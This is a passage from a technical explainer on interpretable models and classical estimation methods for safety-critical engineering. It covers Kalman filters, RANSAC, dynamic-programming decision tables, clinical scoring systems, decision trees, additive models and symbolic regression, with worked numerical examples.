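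The filter depends on a correct motion model and on errors that average zero, are normally distributed with the stated variance and don't depend on earlier errors. The basic version also needs linear relationships between the quantities. Chidambaram and colleagues broke some of these conditions. When they left gravity's pull on the satellite out of the filter's model, the error rose sharply for a few seconds before the filter compensated. When they described the orientation with three angles that changed very rapidly about every 30 seconds, the estimates became spiky, so they switched to a smoother representation.

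If the model is imperfect, the innovations may not average to zero even when every sensor is healthy. *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (2019) notes that this makes the test unreliable. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing* (2026) recommends setting the limit from recorded data instead of using the textbook value when errors don't follow a bell curve or successive errors are related.

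A filter may also be good at detecting a sensor fault but poor at estimating the quantity the sensor measures. *Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data* (2020) applied a Kalman filter to data from a flight test in which a sensor broke just before 2,500 seconds. The warning signal stayed negligible until the sensor broke and then grew, as it should. But before and after the failure, the filter's estimate often disagreed with both the faulty sensor and a working duplicate, so an engineer would have had no good reason to trust it as a substitute for the broken sensor.

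### Why a slow drift passes the test

Suppose the radar warms up and each reading is 1 cm longer than it should be compared with the one before. The filter closes 56% of any gap between prediction and reading, so its estimate drifts along with the radar. The gap grows only until each correction equals the drift per reading:

0.56 × innovation = 0.01 m, so innovation ≈ 0.018 m

Apart from noise, the test ratio is 0.018²/0.09 = 0.0036, roughly a thousandth of the limit, and it stays there however long the drift continues. After 300 readings the estimate is about 3 m too long, enough to make the car in the braking example hit the obstacle at nearly 7 m/s. Drift alone would fail the test only if it reached 33 cm per reading.

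The obvious remedy is to average the innovations, since noise cancels out over time and a constant offset doesn't. The submarine-cable paper takes the mean of the last M innovations and, for one measured quantity, tests

M × (mean innovation)² / variance

against the usual limit. For an offset of 1.8 cm, this needs about 1,070 readings, by which time the radar reads more than 10 m too long. Chidambaram and colleagues average the ratios instead and recommend this for slow drifts. It can reveal a large persistent fault, but here the drift would raise the average ratio only from 1 to 1.0036.

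The gain matters more than the choice of average. If a better motion model lets the engineers reduce the prediction's variance to 0.005, the gain falls to 0.11. The same drift then produces a gap of 9 cm, and the mean of 30 innovations typically exceeds the limit after about 35 readings, when the radar is 35 cm off. But this filter also responds slowly if the obstacle really does start moving unexpectedly.

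Another option is to have the filter estimate the sensor's bias too, as Chidambaram and colleagues did for the gyroscope, but this requires a second source of information. With only a radar and a speed sensor, no calculation can distinguish a constant 1 m radar error from an obstacle 1 m further away.

The test can also reject good readings. If the estimate is 3 m wrong, correct readings fail the test and the filter discards the data it needs to recover. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version, the "kidnapped robot" problem, in which someone moves a robot without its position software detecting it. A filter that represents the position as a single bell curve handles this badly because it can't track several possible positions at once. The failure appears in the records as a long run of rejections, often with innovations that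 all have the same sign.

### Tracking image features by random sampling

A robot can estimate its motion from a camera by finding small distinctive patches, known as features, in one image and matching them with features in the next. NASA's Mars helicopter, for example, navigated by tracking features on the ground. Some matches are wrong, since one corner of a window looks much like another, and averaging all the matches would mix in the wrong ones. Random sample consensus (RANSAC), which Martin Fischler and Robert Bolles published in 1981, avoids this by looking for a motion that many matches agree on:

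1. Pick s matches at random, where s is the smallest number that determines the motion. For flat ground seen in two images, s is 4.
2. Compute the motion that fits them.
3. Count how many of the other matches agree with that motion to within a tolerance, such as two pixels.
4. Repeat, and keep the motion with the most agreement.

The method succeeds if at least one sample contains only correct matches. If a share w of all matches is correct, the probability that a sample is entirely correct is about w^s, and the probability that N samples all fail is (1 − w^s)^N. To succeed with probability p, the program therefore needs

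N = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − w^s)

For p = 0.99 and s = 4, the number of trials rises quickly as matches get worse.

| Correct matches | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 9 |
| 50% | 72 |
| 30% | 567 |
| 20% | 2,876 |

A robot must finish its trials before the next image arrives. If its processor has time for 500 trials, it will almost certainly find a sample with no wrong matches when half the matches are correct, but it will fail about 45% of the time when only 20% are correct. An engineer can therefore predict that the robot will lose track of its motion over blurred or featureless ground. The program can also report the problem as it happens, because the number of agreeing matches drops.

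The formula's value for w^s is slightly too high, because each correct match that the program draws leaves fewer correct ones for the rest of that sample. *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion* (Schönberger, Larsson and Pollefeys, 2025) found this approximation in the vast majority of RANSAC programs, including the most popular open-source ones. Engineers knew it was an approximation, but for decades apparently nobody studied how much harm it did.

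With thousands of matches, the harm is negligible. With 50 matches of which 10 are correct, the exact probability of a clean sample is

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ≈ 0.00091

and not the 0.0016 that w^s gives. The program then needs about 5,050 trials. If it stops after 2,876, its chance of success is about 93%, so it fails seven times as often as its designers intended. When Schönberger and colleagues fitted ellipses to simulated points, of which only 20% were correct, the exact formula improved their broadest accuracy score by 6.1% and required 49% more trials. The repair usually takes only a few lines of code. RANSAC is about as readable as an algorithm can be, and the mistake still survived for more than 40 years, so a readable method is only safer if somebody actually checks it.

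In practice w isn't known in advance, so the program usually estimates it from the best motion found so far. This adds a second assumption, that wrong matches don't agree with one another. Suppose a lorry fills most of the picture as it pulls away from a stationary robot. Most matches lie on the lorry and agree perfectly, so the program stops early and reports that the robot is moving. This failure is harder to notice than a shortage of correct matches because the agreement is high. The error shows only when the result conflicts with another sensor, such as one that counts the turns of the robot's wheels.

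The program discards correct matches in a noisy image if the tolerance is too tight, and counts wrong matches as agreement if it is too loose. *MAGSAC* (2018) reduces this problem by averaging over a range of noise levels, although someone still has to choose the maximum level. Two runs on the same images can also give different answers, so to replay a failure exactly, investigators need the random numbers the program used or the seed that generated them.

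### Decision tables from dynamic programming

The braking rule uses only the present distance and speed, but some decisions depend on what may happen next. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped car that may drive off at any moment. It can brake gently if it starts early, but that may turn out to be unnecessary, and if it waits and the other car is still there, it has to brake harder. Engineers can use dynamic programming to compute the best action for each situation in advance, so the program in the car only has to look it up.

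Engineers list the possible situations (states), the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a penalty for each outcome. The computer looks for the actions with the lowest expected total penalty. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain that the calculation starts at the moment of collision and goes backwards in time. It must go backwards because the penalty for waiting now depends on the best choice available a moment later.

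In the example, a collision carries a penalty of 100. Braking gently three seconds away carries a penalty of 1, which rises to 2 for braking at two seconds and 5 at one second. The table compares these penalties with the expected penalty for waiting, first if the other car has a 70% chance of leaving each second and then if it has a 20% chance.

| Time left | Brake now | Wait, 70% chance of leaving | Wait, 20% chance of leaving |
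|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 |
| 2 seconds | 2 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |
| 3 seconds | 1 | 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |

If cars usually leave, the plan with the lowest expected penalty is to wait until one second remains and then brake hard, but if they usually stay, it is to brake gently at three seconds. If the engineers assumed a 70% chance of leaving each second and the true chance is 20%, their car will have to brake hard in 64% of these encounters. On a wet road it may also crash, because the penalty of 5 for braking at one second applies only if hard braking still stops the car in time.

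The costs assigned to actions and outcomes can also cause errors. Suppose a collision is unavoidable and costs 100 whatever the car does, while braking adds 5. Not braking then has the lowest cost, even though braking would make the impact slower. The calculation is correct, but the engineers forgot to make the cost of a collision depend on its speed.

A prototype based on the collision-avoidance tables for aircraft had a similar problem. According to *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), the computed advice tended to be "clear of conflict" when a near-collision was imminent and unavoidable. To correct this, the developers reused the advice computed for six seconds before the encounter whenever less time remained.

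The grid also causes errors, because distance and speed vary continuously but a table has a limited number of entries. Suppose the distance entries are 5 m apart and the program uses the nearest one. For the car at 20 m/s that must brake at 29 m, the 30 m entry contains "wait" and the 25 m entry contains "brake". The program switches to "brake" at 27.5 m, which is 1.5 m late, and the car hits the obstacle at 4.9 m/s. Entries 1 m apart limit the delay to half a metre, which still allows an impact at up to 2.8 m/s.

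A program can interpolate between neighbouring entries, averaging them with more weight on the closer ones, instead of taking the nearest entry. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) describes linear interpolation between stored costs. Interpolation works well where costs change gradually, but less well where the right action changes abruptly.

The table grows with a finer grid and with each added variable. With 50 steps per variable, two variables need 2,500 states, four need 6.25 million and six need about 15.6 billion. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) notes that this exponential growth makes such tables hard to store on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore leave variables out. A table without road friction, for instance, returns the same advice on ice as on dry asphalt.

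Some tables are small enough for anyone to check. UNECE's lane-keeping regulation has a table of following distances that lists only seven speeds, with gaps for cars ranging from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h. Nobody can read millions of computed entries, but people can read the probabilities, costs and grid that produced them, and look up the entry behind any single decision. After an accident, an investigator can compare what happened with the probabilities in the model. One unlikely event proves little, but if events that should be rare keep occurring, the model is wrong. An action that flips back and forth as the distance crosses a certain value suggests a problem with the grid.

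### Matching the method to the task

A threshold is usually enough when a decision depends on a few reliable measurements. A Kalman filter suits repeated readings with moderate noise, and RANSAC suits large sets of measurements, many of them completely wrong. A decision table is worth the extra work when the timing of an action matters and engineers can estimate what is likely to happen next. Many systems need several of these.

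| Method | Main assumption | What happens if it breaks | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking threshold | Speed, distance, deceleration and delay are as the formula requires | Braking starts too late or is too weak | A recorded value differs from the one in the formula |
| Kalman filter | The motion model is right and errors average zero | The estimate follows a drifting sensor, or the filter rejects good readings | Innovations stay on one side of zero, or a second sensor disagrees |
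| RANSAC | Enough matches are correct, and wrong ones don't agree with each other | The program finds no good motion, or finds that of another object | Few matches agree, or many agree but another sensor contradicts them |
| Decision table | The probabilities, costs and grid fit the real situation | The action is too late, or is wrong in certain states | Supposedly rare events are common, or the action flips at a grid boundary |

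### Where hand-written methods stop working

Engineers have to choose numbers for each method. A radar brake with a Kalman filter already needs seven: the deceleration, the delay, the safety margin, the variances of the prediction and the radar, the rejection limit, and the number of rejections after which the filter restarts. With five plausible values for each, there are 78,125 combinations. Engineers can understand each number separately and still not know how all seven work together.

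For example, a car is following another at 20 m/s when the car in front swerves away and reveals a stationary vehicle 35 m ahead. The braking rule would start braking at 29 m and stop in time, but the measured distance has jumped, so the filter rejects the new readings as errors. If the filter receives ten readings a second and restarts after five rejections, the car travels 10 m before the restart. It then begins braking 25 m from the stationary vehicle and hits it at 8 m/s. The rejection test and the braking rule both worked as designed. Restarting after two rejections would prevent this crash, but the car would then brake for more false echoes.

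Aviation has had the same problem on a larger scale. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry, applies many if-then rules to straight-line predictions of aircraft paths. Katz and colleagues report that any change to the rules or their parameters can affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. Even small changes need extensive analysis before approval, which is one reason the system's successor uses a computed table instead.

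Some inputs are hard to handle with hand-written rules. A black-and-white image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 307,200 brightness values, and a pedestrian who steps into the shade changes thousands of them. No formula relates those values to "person" the way one relates speed to stopping distance. Engineers can write rules for edges or body outlines, but people also crouch, carry umbrellas and stand half-hidden behind parked cars. Gammelli and colleagues make the general point that robots outside factories encounter situations nobody can list in advance.

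The functions that follow recognition can often remain classical. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) places hand-written rules beside a learned driving model. Several of these rules use v² = 2ad, the braking formula without the delay, to compute v, the highest speed from which the car can stop within the distance d. If the car is going faster, they brake it regardless of the learned model's output. With a deceleration a of 8 m/s² and 25 m of clear road, that speed is 20 m/s. The rules only work if d is right, so if the recognition software misses a pedestrian, the computed speed will be too high.

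## Choosing an interpretable model learned from data

Hospitals have thousands of records of pneumonia patients' age, temperature and blood pressure, and of whether they died, but no formula connects these measurements to the chance of dying. Engineers who can't write a rule can train a model on such records and keep it small enough to read. This works best on tables in which every column means something on its own, such as a patient's age rather than a single pixel of an image.

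As a rule of thumb, Rudin and colleagues suggest scoring systems for fairly clean tables when people need to memorise the model, decision trees and rule lists for categories that combine in complicated ways, and additive models for continuous measurements that interact at most in pairs. Engineers can also search for a formula or a short program that fits the data. Examples without a named source are again illustrative.

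### A seizure score with whole-number points

A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points and converts the total into a risk. Critically ill patients can have seizures that show up only on an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) built a scoring system for these patients, called 2HELPS2B, in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*. They used 5,427 recordings from three hospitals, and the score has six items.

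| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Periodic discharges on one side or independently on both, or rhythmic slow waves on one side | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
| Any periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 Hz | 1 |
| "Plus" features (extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a pattern) | 1 |

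Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, then tested it on 2,111 new patients at six centres.

| Total points | Predicted risk | Observed, first study | Observed, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 | 88% | 84% | 93% (5 or more) |
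| 6 or 7 | over 95% | 92% | (in the row above) |

The predicted risks match the formula 1 / (1 + e^(3 − total)), so each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. No patient in the first study had seven points, so the risk for that total comes only from the formula.

The quick way to get whole-number points is to fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and round the weights. Rounding can badly distort the score. For example, if three inputs each have a weight of 0.4, rounding removes all three and lowers the sum by 1.2 for a patient who has all of them. Struck and colleagues instead used RiskSLIM, which searches directly for the best whole-number weights between −10 and 10 with at most six inputs. Its calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted and observed risk, was 2.7%, compared with 8.9% for a conventional logistic regression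 under the same limits. Without the limits, the error fell to 2.0%, but that model had 21 variables and fractional weights, which made it too complex to add up at the bedside.

An engineer can calculate how a wrong input changes the score. If the person reading the EEG misses the brief discharges in a patient who should score four points, the total drops to two and the predicted risk falls from 73% to 27%. Afterwards, anyone can check the six items and find the wrong one.

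The tables also show that the score underestimates risk for patients with two points. In both studies, 34% of these patients had seizures, but the score predicts 27%. The average error in the new patients was only 4.0%, partly because most patients score zero or one. A hospital could correct the underestimate by changing 27% to 34% on its chart, without changing the points.

Other failures come from how people use the score. The first study included no recordings shorter than six hours and advised caution with shorter ones. The 2020 study found that the first hour was enough, with a calibration error of 4.2%, but it counted any finding missing from a patient's records as absent. A hospital that follows this practice will get the same low score whether a result was normal or someone forgot to record it. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care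 Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied the score to 670 routine recordings. The most common item was an earlier seizure, and an item is less useful for telling patients apart when more of them have it.

### Sparse trees and rule lists

A decision tree tests one input at a time until it reaches a leaf. To keep the tree small, a training program can look for the tree that minimizes error rate + λ × number of leaves, where λ is the penalty per leaf described earlier. With λ = 0.01, adding a leaf lowers this sum only if it corrects more than 100 mistakes in 10,000 records.

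Since the 1980s, most programs have grown trees greedily. They choose the split that helps most at each step and never revise it, although they may prune branches later. Suppose a tree's score is its error rate plus 0.01 for each leaf, so lower is better, and a pump fails when exactly one of its two valves is open, with all four combinations equally common. A tree with one leaf is wrong half the time and scores 0.51. Splitting on either valve still leaves half the answers wrong and adds a leaf, which worsens the score to 0.52. A greedy program that judges each split by this score therefore stops at one leaf and misses the tree that splits on both valves, which has four leaves, no errors and a score of 0.04.

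Rudin and colleagues show a similar gap on a classic test problem. CART, a greedy program, produced a tree with 16 leaves that was right on 69.4% of new cases. GOSDT, a newer program that searches for the best tree overall, found one with nine leaves that was right on 73.2%. GOSDT doesn't have to try every tree. Once it has found a tree that scores 0.28 with a penalty of λ = 0.01 per leaf, it can ignore all trees with 28 or more leaves, because their leaf penalty alone is at least 0.28.

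The search still takes much longer with each extra input. In 2021, programs of this kind could handle thousands of records and tens of yes-or-no inputs in about ten minutes. Continuous inputs are harder because a speed column with 1,000 different values can be split in 999 places. Some programs consider only a few of these places, so they may miss the best tree.

For safety work, the leaf penalty has a more serious drawback. Suppose 60 of 10,000 records describe a rare and deadly combination of conditions, and the current tree gets all 60 wrong. A leaf that corrects them cuts the error rate by only 0.6 percentage points, which is less than the penalty for adding it, so the program leaves it out. The finished tree is easy to read but has no branch for the most important hazard. Engineers can prevent this by counting each missed hazard as five ordinary mistakes. The same leaf then lowers the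 error term by 3 percentage points, well above the penalty, so the program includes it.

A tree's output also jumps at each cut-off, so sensor noise can make it flip back and forth when a reading is near one, as a decision table's output does at a grid boundary.

A rule list is a chain of if-then rules, and the first one that applies decides. For example, a garage might use this list:

1. If the brake pads are thinner than 3 mm, replace them.
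2. Otherwise, if the car has driven more than 60,000 km since the last service, inspect it.
3. Otherwise, pass it.

People can easily misread a later rule if they read it apart from the rest of the list. The second rule doesn't apply to high-mileage cars with thin pads, because the first rule already covers them. Some training programs require the predicted risk to fall from each rule to the next, which makes the list more useful in practice but harder to optimise.

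### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

Trees handle gradual effects poorly. If risk rises a little with every year of age, a tree needs many leaves to follow it. An additive model, or GAM, needs only one curve for age. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The constant β₀ sets the baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is an optional term for a pair of inputs and can be shown as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

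The traditional way to fit the curves is backfitting. As Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, describe it, the program refits each curve in turn to whatever the others leave unexplained, until the curves settle. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that also takes the inputs in turn but improves each curve in small steps:

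1. Start with flat curves.
2. Fit a very small tree to the remaining errors, using only the first input, and add a fraction of its output to that input's curve.
3. Do the same for the next input, and go back to the first after the last.
4. Repeat until further rounds no longer reduce the error on data held back from training.
5. Rank the possible pairs by how much they would reduce the remaining errors, and add the best few.

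Each small tree in steps 2 and 3 uses only one input, so the program can add thousands of them together and still end up with one curve per input.

To read a prediction, a person looks up the patient's value on each curve and adds the results. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), give a baseline of about −2.2 for pneumonia deaths, which corresponds to a 10% risk. On their curves, an age of 86 adds 0.35 and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If all the other terms are zero, an 86-year-old with such a fever has a total of

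−2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85

and a risk of 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or about 30%. Without the fever it would be 14%. The same fever adds more percentage points for a patient whose other results already put the risk near 50%, because the curves add up on the logarithmic scale and not in percentages.

### The pneumonia study

Caruana and colleagues were returning to a project from the mid-1990s that had aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one of the project's datasets, they reached an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.)

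The project also trained a model made of readable rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model trained on these records would rate asthmatic patients as low-risk, and a hospital that followed it would send them home instead of to intensive care.

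The team chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had the same fault, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They could also have corrected the networks for asthma, for instance by removing that input and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they didn't know what other faults they had. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example, because pregnant women may also have received especially intensive care.

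Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on one of the project's datasets. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, and had 46 inputs, from age and heart rate to X-ray findings. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many trees) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (many trees) | 0.849 |
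| GAM with single-input curves | 0.854 |
| GAM with ten pair terms | 0.858 |

They did not retrain a neural network for this comparison. They report that the original networks beat logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, which would put the networks at roughly 0.86, so the additive model probably matched them but didn't clearly beat them. Part of the additive model's lead over logistic regression came from using exact values, whereas the logistic regression used ranges that doctors had drawn up, such as ages 40 to 54. The additive model lost about 0.01 when it used those ranges too.

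The new model again linked asthma to lower risk, but this time the link was visible on the asthma graph. Caruana and colleagues describe repairing the model by either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the term doesn't shift the model's predictions up or down overall, because each term averages zero across the training patients. But the model then treats asthma as neutral, so it still underestimates the danger of sending asthmatic patients home. Redrawing is safer, though a doctor has to guess the new value. The test data can't confirm the guess, because the records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive treatment. The repaired model may even score worse on the test data, since the asthmatic patients in it also received the better care.

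The graphs exposed other problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, possibly for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate curve had a strange shape, and the data turned out to contain no heart rates between 40 and 120. For 91% of patients, the recorded value was zero, which meant that the heart rate was normal or had not been measured.

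A neural network trained on these records would almost certainly have learned the asthma pattern, as Caruana and colleagues assume, although nobody demonstrated this. A doctor who suspected the problem could have exposed it by changing the asthma input for some patients and comparing the predictions. But the doctor would have to think of each such problem separately, including those involving chest pain and unrecorded heart rates. With the additive model, a doctor can review all 56 graphs without suspecting anything in advance.

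This advantage shrinks as the model grows. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. No doctor will check all the terms, but usually fewer than 100 matter for a single patient, and the program can sort them by size. Like the tree with 5,000 leaves, this model is readable one prediction at a time but not as a whole.

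### Reading curves as causes

The asthma graph describes what happened to patients under the treatment they received. It can't be used to predict what would happen if a hospital treated them differently, which the hospital needs to know when it decides whom to admit. Every other graph in the model has the same limitation, including those that look sensible.

The graph for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, shows a lower risk for patients who never had the test, presumably because doctors didn't order it for patients who looked well. Skipping the test does not itself lower a patient's risk. If the hospital starts testing everyone, the model can no longer use this information, and if the hospital stops testing to save money, the model will underestimate the risk for very sick patients.

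The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement around 65 may have changed people's insurance or activity, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They also say the jump at 86 could be an artefact of the model. A reader can see the jump but needs other evidence to choose between these explanations.

### Curves nobody can check

Doctors could check the asthma graph because it had only two values. Many graphs are much harder to check. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, writes that the curves and heat maps from EBMs and similar programs are often so irregular that a practitioner can neither interpret them nor compare them with what is known about the subject.

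Koike's remedy is to allow only simple shapes. A bivariate additive model (BAM) adds up a small number of components, each of which depends on two inputs and forms a single smooth hill or valley:

f(z) = a × exp(−d² / 2)

Here a is the height, which is negative for a valley, and d is the distance of the point z from the centre, scaled by the width of the hill. The hill can be tilted and steeper on one side than the other, so eight numbers describe it completely: one height, two coordinates for the centre, one angle and four widths. During training, each component starts with a mixture of all the inputs, and the program gradually narrows this to two. The result depends on the random starting values, so Koike trains the model ten times and keeps the version that fits the training data best.

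A version with three components predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. One component raises the chance of survival for women in first class, another lowers it for adults in the lower classes, and the last raises it slightly for women travelling without a spouse or siblings. For one passenger who died, the components contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. Adding the baseline of −0.010 gives a total of −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival.

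Koike tested a version with 15 components on six datasets and describes its accuracy as comparable to that of standard GAMs, which is slightly generous. Its average result was worse than that of an EBM without pair terms on four of the six, mostly by small amounts. It did far better on bike rentals because the effect of the hour there depends strongly on other inputs. Its typical error was 66 rentals an hour, compared with 100 for the EBM without pair terms and 49 for an EBM with them.

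The *Titanic* model is easy to read, but it has three components, and the accuracy figures come from models with 15. Koike did not test whether people understand either version better than an EBM. The hill shape also causes a failure that an engineer can predict from the formula. Every hill flattens to zero far from its centre, so the model returns its baseline for a sufficiently extreme input. If a BAM estimates a battery's fire risk from data that end at 60 °C, it may report an ordinary risk at 120 °C. An EBM's curve normally stays at its last value beyond the data, which is also wrong but less dangerous here. Koike suggests trying other simple shapes, such as curves that only rise or only fall, which would suit the battery better.

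*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) replaces heat maps with several labelled curves. Its model of bike rentals has one curve for the effect of the hour on working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the working-day curve adds 246 rentals to the prediction, while the day-off curve subtracts 122. A plain GAM has to average the two, and a GAM with pair terms spreads the effect of the hour over one curve and seven heat maps.

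This paper did test readers, asking 25 people how a prediction changes with the hour. They got 54% of the questions right with the labelled curves and 34% with the heat maps. The 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert got 65% and 31%. Everyone saw the two models in the same order, so practice may account for some of the difference. For safety, the low scores matter more than the gap between them. Even this group misread the clearer graphs about a third of the time, so a team should test its reviewers on questions with known answers before relying on their reading.

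### Correlated inputs and rival models

When two inputs nearly always move together, a model can split the weight between them in any proportion without changing its predictions. Suppose a car has two wheel-speed sensors, A and B, and a model should output 0.1 times the speed. As long as the sensors agree, all three sets of weights in this table give exactly that output.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Output at 20 m/s | Output if A fails and reads zero |
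|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 2 | −4 |

The training data can't show which version is better, but the versions fail very differently when a sensor breaks. A reader of the last one might also conclude that a higher speed reading from sensor B makes the situation safer.

In the hospital readmission model, for example, the four largest terms for one patient with a 93% predicted risk all count inpatient visits: 0.31 for all visits ever, 0.30 for the last 12 months, 0.28 for the last six and 0.21 for the last three. A visit last month counts in all four. Their sum of 1.11 triples the odds, so a doctor can conclude that frequent admissions matter a great deal, but can learn very little from how the model divides that sum among the four periods. Engineers can avoid the problem by merging such inputs before training, for instance by counting each visit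 in only one period.

Many different models may fit the data almost equally well, even when the inputs aren't strongly correlated. Rudin and colleagues see this as good for accuracy, since one of those models may be simple. But it makes learning from the model harder, because a slightly different sample can produce a different set of graphs. Jia and colleagues tested how EBM software normally picks pair terms. When it chose eight pairs from between 100 and 400 records, only 55% to 60% of them matched the pairs it chose from 500. A reviewer who studies the heat map for one of these pairs may be looking for meaning in a pair that was chosen only because of which records were sampled.

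The labelled-curve models were more stable, but not completely stable. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports refitting them five times on overlapping parts of each dataset. For 71% of the inputs, the curve depended on the same other inputs, or on none, in all five refits.

A team can do the same check before release and give little weight to any pattern that doesn't appear consistently. Rudin and colleagues go further and recommend building many interpretable models and letting subject experts choose between them. This helps remove nonsense, but experts may also prefer the model that agrees with them and lose a true relation nobody expected. After an accident, investigators can use the graphs to see exactly how the installed model reached its output, even if another model would have fitted the data just as well. But they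 can't tell from the graphs whether the relation the model used exists in the world.

### Formulas and programs found by search

Symbolic regression searches for a formula rather than a set of weights or curves. The program starts with random combinations of inputs, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication and powers. It fits the constants, scores each formula on its error and length, and makes new candidates by changing or combining the best ones. After many rounds, it usually returns the best formula found at each length, and the engineer chooses one.

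A short formula is easy to read but can be wrong outside the range of the data. For example, engineers who don't know the braking formula might measure a test car's stopping distance at speeds from 5 to 20 m/s. If the car decelerates at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s, the true distance is v²/16 + 0.2v. A search for formulas that fit the measurements also finds a shorter one, 0.152 × v^1.75.

| Speed | True distance | Shorter formula |
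|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.6 m | 2.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 8.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 17.1 m | 17.4 m |
| 20 m/s | 29.0 m | 28.8 m |
| 40 m/s | 108.0 m | 96.7 m |

Up to 20 m/s the two differ by at most about 30 cm, which measurement errors could easily hide, so a search that rewards brevity may well select the wrong one. With the wrong one, a car travelling at 40 m/s starts braking 11 m too late and hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s.

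An engineer has a good chance of catching this by reading the formula. Dividing the square of a speed by a deceleration gives a distance, but a speed to the power of 1.75 has no obvious physical meaning. The engineer can also restrict the search to formulas with consistent units. A neural network fitted to the same four speeds could be just as wrong at 40 m/s, but it would have no odd exponent to alert the engineer.

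A language model can take over proposing candidates. It writes a short formula or program, ordinary software fits the constants and measures the error, and the next request includes the best attempts. Because the language model was trained on physics textbooks, it will probably propose v²/(2a) early, whereas a random search might take thousands of attempts. It may also keep proposing the textbook formula and leave out the delay of this particular car.

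The language model is not part of the finished system. Engineers can review, test and freeze the program it wrote like any other code. They should check the code itself rather than rely on its comments, which, like post-hoc explanations, may not match what the program does. For example, a comment may read "allow for brake delay" above a line that makes no such allowance. A search that keeps adding special cases to reduce the error can also produce a program with hundreds of branches, whose behavior is no easier to predict than that of a very large decision tree.

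## Measuring how much accuracy is given up

Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on carefully prepared, structured data with meaningful inputs. Many engineers instead expect a readable model to be less accurate than a black box, because a model small enough to read has to leave some patterns out. Both can be right, since readable models may lose some accuracy, but almost none on most tabular datasets.

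Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, make the cost measurable. For each permitted level of complexity, they look for the model with the lowest error:

minimise error(*m*) subject to complexity(*m*) ≤ ℓ

The accuracy given up is the extra error from lowering the limit ℓ. One of their examples estimates a child's age from height and weight. The mean squared error is 2.04 with no inputs and 0.25 with both. Their figures imply an error of about 0.42 for the best model that uses height alone, so leaving out weight adds about 0.17. That increase may be worth accepting, because the two-input model subtracts 0.94 times the weight, and a reader could easily conclude that heavier children are younger.

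The best simple model can't be more accurate than the best complex one on the training data, because the complex models include the simple ones. It may be more accurate on new data, since a complex model can learn chance patterns in its training data.

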